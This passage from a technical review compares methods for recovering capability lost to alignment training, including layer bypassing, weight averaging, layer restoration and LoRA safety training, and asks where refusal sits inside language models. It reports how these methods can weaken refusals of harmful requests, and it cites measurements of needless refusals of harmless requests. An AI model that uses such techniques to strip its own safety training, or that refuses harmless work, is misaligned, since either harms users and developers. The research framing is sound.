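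Neither the abstract nor the team's summary mentions a test of refusals or harmful requests. Judging by Wizwand's label, the AIR-Bench score probably isn't one either, although one of the several benchmarks with that name measures how often models refuse risky requests. No other group appears to have published a refusal test for earlier-layer decoding, so for now any prediction must rest on indirect evidence.

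### Alignment strength as a setting

The clearest measurements of the trade-off between aligned behaviour and capability come from a method that adds a layer rather than skipping any. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built models whose alignment strength users can set at inference time. They started with a reference model that had only supervised tuning. They copied its bottom layer, set the copy's output weights to zero so that it passed its input on unchanged, and inserted it before the original layers. They then trained only this copy, called the layer adapter, using DPO.

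At inference, the model processes the text along two routes, one with the adapter and one without. Each route produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the decoder combines the two sets of scores:

z = λ z_aligned + (1 − λ) z_reference

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the aligned model. Values in between weaken the effect of the preference training, and values above 1 exaggerate it. The probabilities are proportional to π_ref × (π_aligned/π_ref)^λ. In theory, training would have produced the same probabilities if the penalty for moving away from the reference model had been β/λ instead of β. The equivalence is exact for whole answers but only approximate when the decoder applies the formula token by token.

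Suppose the reference route gives the next step of a calculation a score of 2.0 and a friendly remark 1.0, while the aligned route gives them 1.6 and 1.8. If these are the only two options, the probability of continuing the calculation is 73% at λ = 0, 45% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 2.

Zhu and colleagues tested two models at five settings.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA |
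|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 54.29 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 54.83 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 56.90 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 57.92 | 59.98 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 61.07 |

As λ increases from 0 to 2, Qwen loses 16.72 points on GSM8K and gains 4.68 on TruthfulQA. Llama loses 2.27 points on GSM8K, a difference of about 30 problems that could be due to chance, and gains 6.78 on TruthfulQA. The researchers call the loss in reasoning slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen.

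The upper half of the range exaggerates the training, so λ = 1 is the more realistic comparison. At that setting, Qwen has already lost 9.5 points on GSM8K, but Llama has gained 3.6. Turning alignment off would therefore have lowered Llama's scores on both tests. The alignment tax evidently depends a lot on the model, so a method that assumes every aligned model has lost capabilities will sometimes try to recover ones that were never lost.

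Some of Qwen's loss on GSM8K may not come from weaker arithmetic. The prompts contained no worked examples, so a chattier model could have lost points for the form of its answers, as InstructGPT probably did on DROP. TruthfulQA is also a narrow measure of alignment, and the change was much larger on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. Qwen's win rate there rose from 8.3% at λ = 0 to 45.1% at λ = 1.

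Stronger alignment can also make instruction following worse. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a language model grades both answers out of 10. As λ increased from 0 to 2, Qwen's average score rose from 7.43 to 8.51 on the first question but fell from 7.01 to 5.58 on the follow-up. In one example, the model had just answered a puzzle about five parked cars. When the user then asked for the car colours "from last to first", it listed popular car colours in general, without referring to the puzzle.

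Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower follow-up score to their preference data, which contained no follow-up questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO training on the same data raised the score to 7.80. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and λ = 0.3 for the second recovered most of the loss, giving a follow-up score of 7.71. The best alignment strength therefore varied even within one conversation.

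These experiments show that preference training can lower a model's GSM8K score by almost ten points without changing any weights in its last layers. Those layers may still have contributed to the drop, because the adapter changes the vectors they receive. The experiments don't test bypassing the last layers, since both routes run through them and use their output.

The team also ran DPO on only a few layers of Llama3.1-8B at a time. Training the top three layers gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 10.4%, compared with 25.3% for the bottom three and 26.2% for the whole model. This result comes from a single choice of training settings and shows only where preferences are easy to learn, which may differ from where ordinary training stores them. Still, if alignment training worked mainly through the last layers, training the top three would probably have done better.

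### How deep refusal sits

Refusal of harmful requests also seems to depend mostly on layers well below the top. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared how four small aligned models process ordinary and harmful questions. They put every question into the same template, so that the vector at the last position of the prompt started out the same for every question, and measured how far these vectors had moved apart at each layer.

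In the early layers, the representations of an ordinary and a harmful question were no further apart than those of two ordinary ones. A gap opened in the middle layers and later levelled off. The base versions of three of the models had no such gap, which suggests that alignment training created it. In Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini, the layers that mattered most for refusal were between about a fifth of the way and halfway through the network.

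Li, Yao and colleagues also gave the base version of Llama-3-8B the second half of the aligned version's layers. The model's answers became more logical, but it still showed no ability to refuse harmful questions. In this model, at least, the late layers seem to help with answering rather than refusing.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran similar tests on two newer pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a matching model without that training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's layers into the other model and counted how many harmful requests it then refused. They used 90 requests per pair, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered before the layers were copied.

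| Layers copied | Refusals, Qwen-based pair | Refusals, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 6 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Middle five | 21 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Last five | 13 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| First half | 29 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Second half | 38 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

The Llama pair fits the earlier finding well, but the Qwen-based pair doesn't. In the Qwen-based pair, the second half of the network carried over at least as much refusal as the first, and the last five layers alone carried over some. When Zong and colleagues copied only the feed-forward parts, in blocks of four layers, the same block, about a third of the way through the network, was always the most useful. But adding more blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so the layers don't contribute independently, and the number of refusals measured for one group of layers is a poor guide to what those layers do in the complete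 model.

One study, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), points the other way. It examined models that answer questions about images and sometimes withhold an answer for safety reasons, and found that the late layers had the strongest causal influence on whether they did so. The models still had the visual information internally, and alignment seemed to determine whether they expressed it.

This explanation resembles the Qwen team's account of reasoning, but here the developer may have intended the suppression. The results for text models could be compatible with this explanation if the middle layers detect a harmful request and the late layers then produce the refusal. Image models may also work differently from text models.

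### What this predicts for a bypass of the last few layers

If the middle layers determine whether the model refuses, the residual stream already carries that information when it reaches the last few layers. A readout taken one or two layers early should then usually still produce a refusal. The copying experiments support this only partly. They show that refusal can survive without safety training in the late layers, but every layer still ran and the model still chose its tokens from the last one, so they don't show whether refusal survives when the late layers are skipped.

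Confident Decoding's search rule should offer some additional protection, because it rarely moves away from the last layer when that layer is almost certain of the next token. Yang and colleagues found that alignment training can leave a model with barely more than one plausible token even at the start of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. Clear refusals should therefore mostly survive. Responses to borderline requests are more likely to change, because the model may be less certain whether to help or warn.

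The position of a changed token matters too. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer. ("Deep" in the title refers to position in the text, not to layers.) Even base models gave far fewer harmful answers when the answer already began with a refusal. A bypass that changes one token in a thousand may therefore have a large effect on refusals or none, depending on whether those tokens come at the start of answers. The overall share of changed tokens is a useful warning sign in maths, but it would not distinguish between these two cases.

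There is another reason why results from maths benchmarks may not carry over to harmful requests. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that harmful intent in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) can be detected from how entropy changes across the intermediate layers. Confident Decoding might therefore use an earlier layer instead of the last one more or less often on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts, but the finding doesn't indicate which.

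The Qwen team's explanation is also in tension with the hope that its method is harmless. If alignment training acts mainly through the last layers, bypassing them might recover reasoning, but it should also weaken the cautions and formats that the same training added. The bypass is less risky if refusal depends on the middle layers, but then much of the effect of alignment training is in layers that the bypass doesn't skip. Both could be partly true if training changed style in the last layers and refusal in the middle ones. That would be the best case for Confident Decoding, although the weak results from training only the top layers of Llama don't favour it.

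An easy and direct test would be to have the same model answer harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, with ordinary decoding and with Confident Decoding. The harmless requests are necessary because safety training often causes needless refusals. When Zong and colleagues copied all the feed-forward weights in the Qwen-based pair, the model refused 63 of the 90 harmful requests but also 11 of 30 harmless ones. Counting refusals separately for each group would show whether Confident Decoding weakens safety, reduces needless refusals, or both. Format-following could be tested with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required file structure.

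A developer could also limit the risk by using the bypass only during the model's reasoning and ordinary decoding for the answer, as LED does by default. The last layer would then still control the format and tone of what the user reads. The reasoning might already determine whether the model helps or refuses, so this would not replace a test on harmful requests.

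## Fixes that change the weights, and how they compare

Layer skipping leaves the aligned model's weights unchanged and bypasses layers at every token. Developers can also change the weights, either by altering alignment training so that the model loses less capability or by editing the model afterward. Several experiments with these fixes treated groups of layers separately, so they also provide evidence on whether the damage is in the last layers.

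### Pretraining text and the KL penalty

OpenAI's released recipe for InstructGPT, called PPO-ptx (2022), combines two fixes in one training objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average is over prompts x and the model's own answers y, and r is the reward model's score. The second average is over passages z of pretraining text.

The term with β is the KL penalty. If the model now gives an answer 100 times the probability that the reference model gave it, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points of reward. The penalty discourages large changes, but only in answers to the prompts used for RLHF, which are mostly requests to an assistant. A model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and still get worse at other kinds of text. The term with γ addresses this by continuing some ordinary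 pretraining alongside RLHF.

Adding pretraining text to InstructGPT's training fully restored its SQuADv2 score when the prompt included worked examples, but recovered little of the loss on DROP when the prompt had none. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuADv2 scores.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares more of these fixes on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. The researchers had the model write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Stopping early, penalising the distance between old and new weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs all reduced these losses but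 also lowered the reward.

Replaying pretraining text did worse than averaging the weights from before and after RLHF on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The researchers attribute this to the replayed text covering only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The experiment compares replay with averaging rather than with plain RLHF, so it doesn't contradict InstructGPT's result. Replay is also impractical for most outside developers, who rarely have access to a model's pretraining data.

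### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models can lose a lot of capability when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by fine-tuning all the weights of s1.1-32B, a larger version of the reasoning-tuned Qwen model from the pruning tests, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the data, each refusal follows the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!". In the other, taken from the SafeChain dataset, each refusal follows a long stretch of reasoning.

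| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After training on direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved average accuracy, leaving the model worse at all three tests than before it learned to reason. Reasoned refusals lowered average accuracy by 7 points but left many more harmful answers than direct refusals did. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, reasoned refusals lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without making the model safer (harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%).

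The training on direct refusals took ten minutes on eight processors, so it seems unlikely to have erased the model's mathematical ability. The model may instead have learned to stop reasoning after a sentence, or to refuse harmless questions. Measuring the length of its reasoning and counting its refusals on the maths problems would test this. If the model has learned to reason only briefly, choosing the layer separately for each token would help only if it also restored the long reasoning.

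Huang and colleagues used only supervised tuning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, after warming up the model with supervised training and selecting moderately difficult examples. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other fixes, including using safety examples written by a reasoning model and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

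### Low-rank updates

Restricting how the weights can change is a simpler fix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the scale. A 4,096 by 14,336 matrix has about 59 million entries, but at rank r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 18,432 numbers. The correction is then always a multiple of B, and the match between the input and A determines its size. Ideally the multiple would be large for a harmful request and close to zero for a maths problem.

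Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the direct-refusal data from *Safety Tax* to train three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to the original level on maths, science and programming tests. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. The safety tax therefore depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the refusal data.

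Rank 1 was enough to get the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and reasoning. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained only some of the layers, training 16 middle layers was often enough, and training early or late layers gave worse results. This agrees with the evidence that refusal depends mostly on layers below the top.

The results also bear on the Qwen team's idea that alignment harms reasoning by adding low-rank perturbations to the residual stream. In the largest model, full fine-tuning changed most layers by matrices with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. (Stable rank measures roughly how many directions a change is spread over.) These widely spread changes caused the harm, while rank-1 changes caused little, so low rank alone does not make an update harmful. However, refusal training differs from preference training, and a high-rank weight change could still disturb the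 residual stream mainly along a few directions.

LoRA is not a general solution to the alignment tax. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it for safety training on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it no longer prevented capability loss. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a low-rank update works well if the new task needs few directions and the old skill depends on many. They did not test jailbreaks, so their safety results apply only to plainly worded harmful requests. In the OpenLLaMA-3B experiments, where the aim was general helpfulness, LoRA reduced the alignment tax but also led to a lower reward.

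### Training only some of the layers

If preference training causes damage in certain layers, a developer could exclude those layers from it. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) applied DPO to one third of the layers at a time. The paper's first version reported that training the last third gave the best logic and factual accuracy, and that training any one of the thirds avoided the alignment tax. An audit later found that the old pipeline tokenized text incorrectly at the boundary between prompt and answer. The current version, with tests from July 2026, excludes the old models from its main results and reaches a different conclusion.

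In the new experiments, Zhang and Dong trained LoRA adapters in the attention parts of the model on 10,000 preference pairs. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 because the model is initially identical to its reference. The table shows how far this loss fell on new pairs, in thousandths, so higher numbers mean that the model learned the preferences better.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
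|---|---|---|
| Earliest group | 1.2 | 23.2 |
| Middle third | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| Best group | 17.8 | 37.3 |
| Latest group | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| All layers, same number of trainable weights as the middle third | 7.6 | 24.8 |
| All layers, about three times as many trainable weights | 19.0 | 38.6 |

The best group of layers to train was 13 to 21 in Qwen and 6 to 16 in Llama, counting from zero. Training the last layers was much less effective, as in Zhu and colleagues' DPO experiments on Llama.

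Zhang and Dong also tested where preferences end up when training can change every layer. In the models with adapters in all layers, they switched off the adapters in two thirds of the layers at a time. With only the middle third's adapters on, Qwen kept 77% of the improvement and Llama kept 65%. With only the last third's on, they kept 29% and 13%.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the view that preference training acts mainly through the last layers. The evidence is limited because the adapters did not change the feed-forward parts and the training was light. Even with adapters in all layers, the models preferred the chosen answer in only about 60% of new pairs. Longer training of all the weights might affect the last layers more.

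A lower loss didn't reliably give better answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, ratings from two judge models and from people showed no clear difference between training the selected middle layers and training all layers. For Llama, training all layers scored better with both judge models. The main tests include no maths or programming benchmark, so they don't show whether training only the middle layers reduces the alignment tax. This method's clearest advantage is that it uses about 18 GiB less memory than spreading the same number of trainable weights over all layers.

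### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Once training is finished, a developer can partly undo it by averaging two versions of the model:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_aligned

Here θ stands for all the weights. A weight that is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the aligned model becomes 0.24 at λ = 0.4. The result is a single model of the same size. This differs from Flexible Realignment, which mixes the two models' outputs, because each averaged layer passes its result to the next averaged layer.

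The use of this method against the alignment tax goes back to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, where the "base" was a model with instruction tuning but no RLHF. At a given level of reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the other fixes. In tests that averaged different parts of the network separately, averaging only the lower layers consistently improved both reward and benchmark scores. The paper suggests that lower layers hold features that both kinds of task can use, such as word representations, so combining two versions gives the model more features to use.

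This means that at least some of what averaging recovers comes from layers that a late bypass never changes, though it doesn't rule out damage in higher layers. The researchers used this finding to refine the method, giving each part of the network its own λ and choosing the values that maximise reward.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights of pretrained models with those of their official instruction-tuned versions. They mainly averaged along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and other variants gave similar results. Some mixtures were more accurate than both original models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4% and 39.8%, and those of the 27-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% and 47.8%. The best mixtures beat the instruct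 versions by more than 4 points, so they beat the base versions by more than 1.4 points for the 12B model and 2.4 points for the 27B model.

Gains over the better parent were small in Llama-3.1-8B. On GPQA, a mixture with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruct model. On BBH, the best mixture practically tied with the instruct model, at 51.0% to 50.7%. Choosing the best λ after seeing the results also overstates the mixtures' gains. For larger models, however, accuracy changed smoothly with λ, and Hu and colleagues found that a default of 0.5 worked well across benchmarks.

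Averaging also reduced overconfidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident but right 40% of the time, the gap is 0.5. Instruction tuning raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.02 to 0.53. On GPQA, the Llama mixture had a calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruct model. Confident Decoding would probably make calibration worse, because it replaces the last layer's prediction only when another layer's is more confident.

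Instruction following declined and toxicity increased as the mixture moved towards the base model, although no mixture was less safe than the base model. Values of λ above 1 badly damaged the models.

### Putting a block of layers back

Selective Layer Restoration (SLR) replaces a continuous block of layers in the aligned model with the same layers from the base model. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) developed it in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* to restore variety rather than accuracy. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a US national park, for example, the post-trained model answered "Yellowstone" eight times in a row, while the SLR version named eight different parks.

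To choose the block, they used prompts such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]", which have a known set of valid answers. For every possible block, they ran these steps:

1. Build the hybrid model and compute its next-token distribution for 40 such prompts.
2. Measure validity, the total probability of the valid answers.
3. Rescale the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1 and compute their entropy, which measures diversity.
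4. Discard the block if validity falls below 90% of the post-trained model's.

The block to restore is the remaining one with the highest entropy. If a post-trained model always answers 3, its entropy is 0. If a hybrid gives 7% of its probability to invalid text and spreads the rest evenly over the six digits, its entropy is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and its validity is 0.93, so it would pass. A model with 32 layers has about 500 possible blocks, and the search took 30 minutes to an hour on one processor.

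The search selected layers 12 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 17 to 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the 14 layers above the block keep their post-trained weights, so bypassing the last few layers would not affect the block that SLR restores. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the search selected the top 16, layers 12 to 27, so the block includes the last layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of layers by restoring the same number at the start or end of the model. The table shows results on 40 questions that have many correct answers, with each question asked 128 times. Each cell gives the entropy of the correct answers, followed by the percentage of answers that were correct.

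| Version | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 1.44 (98.6%) | 0.66 (99.9%) | 0.77 (99.4%) |
| Post-trained model, temperature 1.5 | 1.95 (98.2%) | 0.94 (98.5%) | 1.26 (99.0%) |
| Weights averaged with the base model | 1.76 (98.1%) | 0.92 (97.7%) | 0.97 (99.3%) |
| First layers restored | 1.41 (97.0%) | 0.62 (97.4%) | 0.79 (99.2%) |
| Last layers restored | 1.77 (90.1%) | 1.51 (69.5%) | 1.57 (95.1%) |
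| SLR | 2.32 (96.8%) | 1.58 (97.8%) | 1.83 (97.8%) |

In Llama and Gemma, SLR increased variety more than restoring the last layers did, and with fewer errors. In Gemma, restoring the last layers still produced about three quarters of SLR's gain in entropy, so post-training seems to reduce variety partly in those layers too. The loss of correct answers when they are restored suggests that the post-trained last layers help the model answer correctly, or that pretrained last layers don't work well with post-trained middle ones.

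The Qwen results contradict each other. The search selected the top 16 layers, so "Last layers restored" and "SLR" should be the same model, yet one was correct 69.5% of the time and the other 97.8%. Either the paper gives the wrong block for Qwen or one of the two tests contains an error. The case for restoring middle layers therefore rests on two models rather than three.

Diversity in creative writing reportedly rose by 42.5% while quality fell by 2.1%, as graded by another model. The diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories are identical in all three versions tested, which looks like a copying error, but without Qwen the average diversity gain would still be about 39%.

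To test reasoning, Zhang and colleagues gave each model 100 GSM8K questions that its post-trained version had answered wrongly under greedy decoding. Averaged over many samples, SLR raised accuracy from 4.5% to 15.4% in Llama, from 7.4% to 32.2% in Qwen and from 1.1% to 21.2% in Gemma. These gains are large, but the choice of questions exaggerates them. A model will score poorly on questions selected because it failed them, and almost any other model of similar skill will do better. The test also leaves out questions the post-trained model got right, where SLR could only lower accuracy.

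Suppose a model solves 85% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and a fix repairs 15.4% of the remaining 198. That adds about 30 correct answers. If the fix makes the model fail 3% of the 1,121 problems it previously solved, it loses about 34 correct answers and overall accuracy falls. SLR may still improve reasoning when a user can check many samples, but these results don't show that it improves ordinary accuracy.

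### What each method requires

The practical differences are clearer than the differences in performance. In the table below, "switchable" means that a server can apply the method to one request and not to another.

| Method | What it needs | Preparation | Extra cost per token | Switchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | Weights, preference data and pretraining text | Full RLHF run | None | No |
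| LoRA safety training | Weights and refusal examples | Short training run | None if merged into the weights | Yes, if the adapter stays separate |
| DPO on selected layers | Weights and preference pairs | Training run, plus a search for the layers | None if merged | Yes, if the adapters stay separate |
| Weight averaging | Aligned and base weights | No training, but tests to choose λ | None | Only with a second model in memory |
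| SLR | Aligned and base weights | Search of 30 to 60 minutes | None | Only with a second copy of the restored layers |
| Confident Decoding | Aligned weights | None | Under 2%, as reported | Yes |
| LED | Aligned weights | None | About 1% to 4% for small batches | Yes |
| DeLask | Aligned weights | Tests to choose the settings | Probably high | Yes |

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so a company serving a model could use any of them, but a customer who can only send prompts can use none. For people who download models, the main difference is that weight averaging and SLR require the base checkpoint, while a bypass does not.

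Confident Decoding is easier to switch on and off than SLR. It leaves the KV cache unchanged, so a server can turn it on for the reasoning and off for the final answer without recomputing anything. A server could also switch SLR on or off by storing both versions of the restored layers, which in Llama means six extra layers, or about 1.3 billion weights. But switching in the middle of an answer would leave the other version's keys and values in the cache, so the server would have to recompute them or accept a mismatch.

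Changing the weights is simpler for a model that always runs the same way. The resulting model runs in ordinary software at the original speed, and a developer can test its safety once before release instead of testing every setting that users can choose in a switchable decoder.

### Gains and side effects

| Method | Reported effect on capability | Evidence on aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | Up to 18 points recovered on SQuADv2 | Labelers strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's |
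| LoRA safety training | Reasoning close to the level before safety training | About as safe as after full fine-tuning; no jailbreak tests |
| DPO on selected layers | Reasoning benchmarks not among the main tests | As good as training all layers in some models, worse in Llama |
| Weight averaging | Over 4 points above the instruct model on MMLU-Pro in two models | Instruction following falls and toxicity rises towards the base model |
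| SLR | More variety; 11 to 25 points on questions the original model failed | Slightly lower writing quality; refusals not among the tests |
| Confident Decoding | Up to 6.5 points on GPQA-Diamond | No published refusal test |
| LED | 0.6 points in pass@1 on average | Off by default in the final answer |
| DeLask | 2.0 points on TruthfulQA MC1 and 0.5 on GSM8K | No refusal test among the reported results |

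These gains can't be ranked because they come from different models and benchmarks and measure different things. Confident Decoding's 6.5 points is the largest of several gains over ordinary decoding. LoRA's result is the loss it avoids, which can look very large if the alternative is as damaging as the direct-refusal training of s1.1-32B. The MMLU-Pro gains compare a mixture with the weaker of the two models it combines, and SLR's gains on GSM8K apply only to questions chosen because the original model failed them.

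The closest to a direct comparison is the test of SLR against a higher temperature, which compares a change in weights with a change in decoding on the same models and questions. SLR at a temperature of 1 gave more varied answers than the post-trained model at 1.5 in all three models, and slightly more wrong answers. But temperature only reshapes the last layer's prediction, so the test doesn't show how SLR would compare with LED or another method that uses earlier layers.

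A fair comparison would take one aligned model with a public base version and test it in three ways: with Confident Decoding, with its weights averaged with the base's at λ = 0.5, and with a block of layers restored. Each version would get the same maths questions, including those the original model got right, as well as the same harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. All settings would be chosen using separate questions.

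The same setup could test the Qwen team's explanation. Restoring only the last few layers to their pretrained weights undoes alignment training's changes to them but keeps what they learned in pretraining. If alignment damaged those layers, this hybrid should reason better than the aligned model, and Confident Decoding should help it less. Zhang and colleagues built such hybrids by restoring 6 to 16 of the top layers, but they tested only the variety of their outputs and their short factual answers.

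A researcher could make the test more gradual with weight averaging, by applying Confident Decoding to mixtures with λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If alignment training causes the late damage, the share of changed answers that are improvements should grow with λ. If pretraining causes it, the share should already be high at λ = 0 and change little as λ increases.
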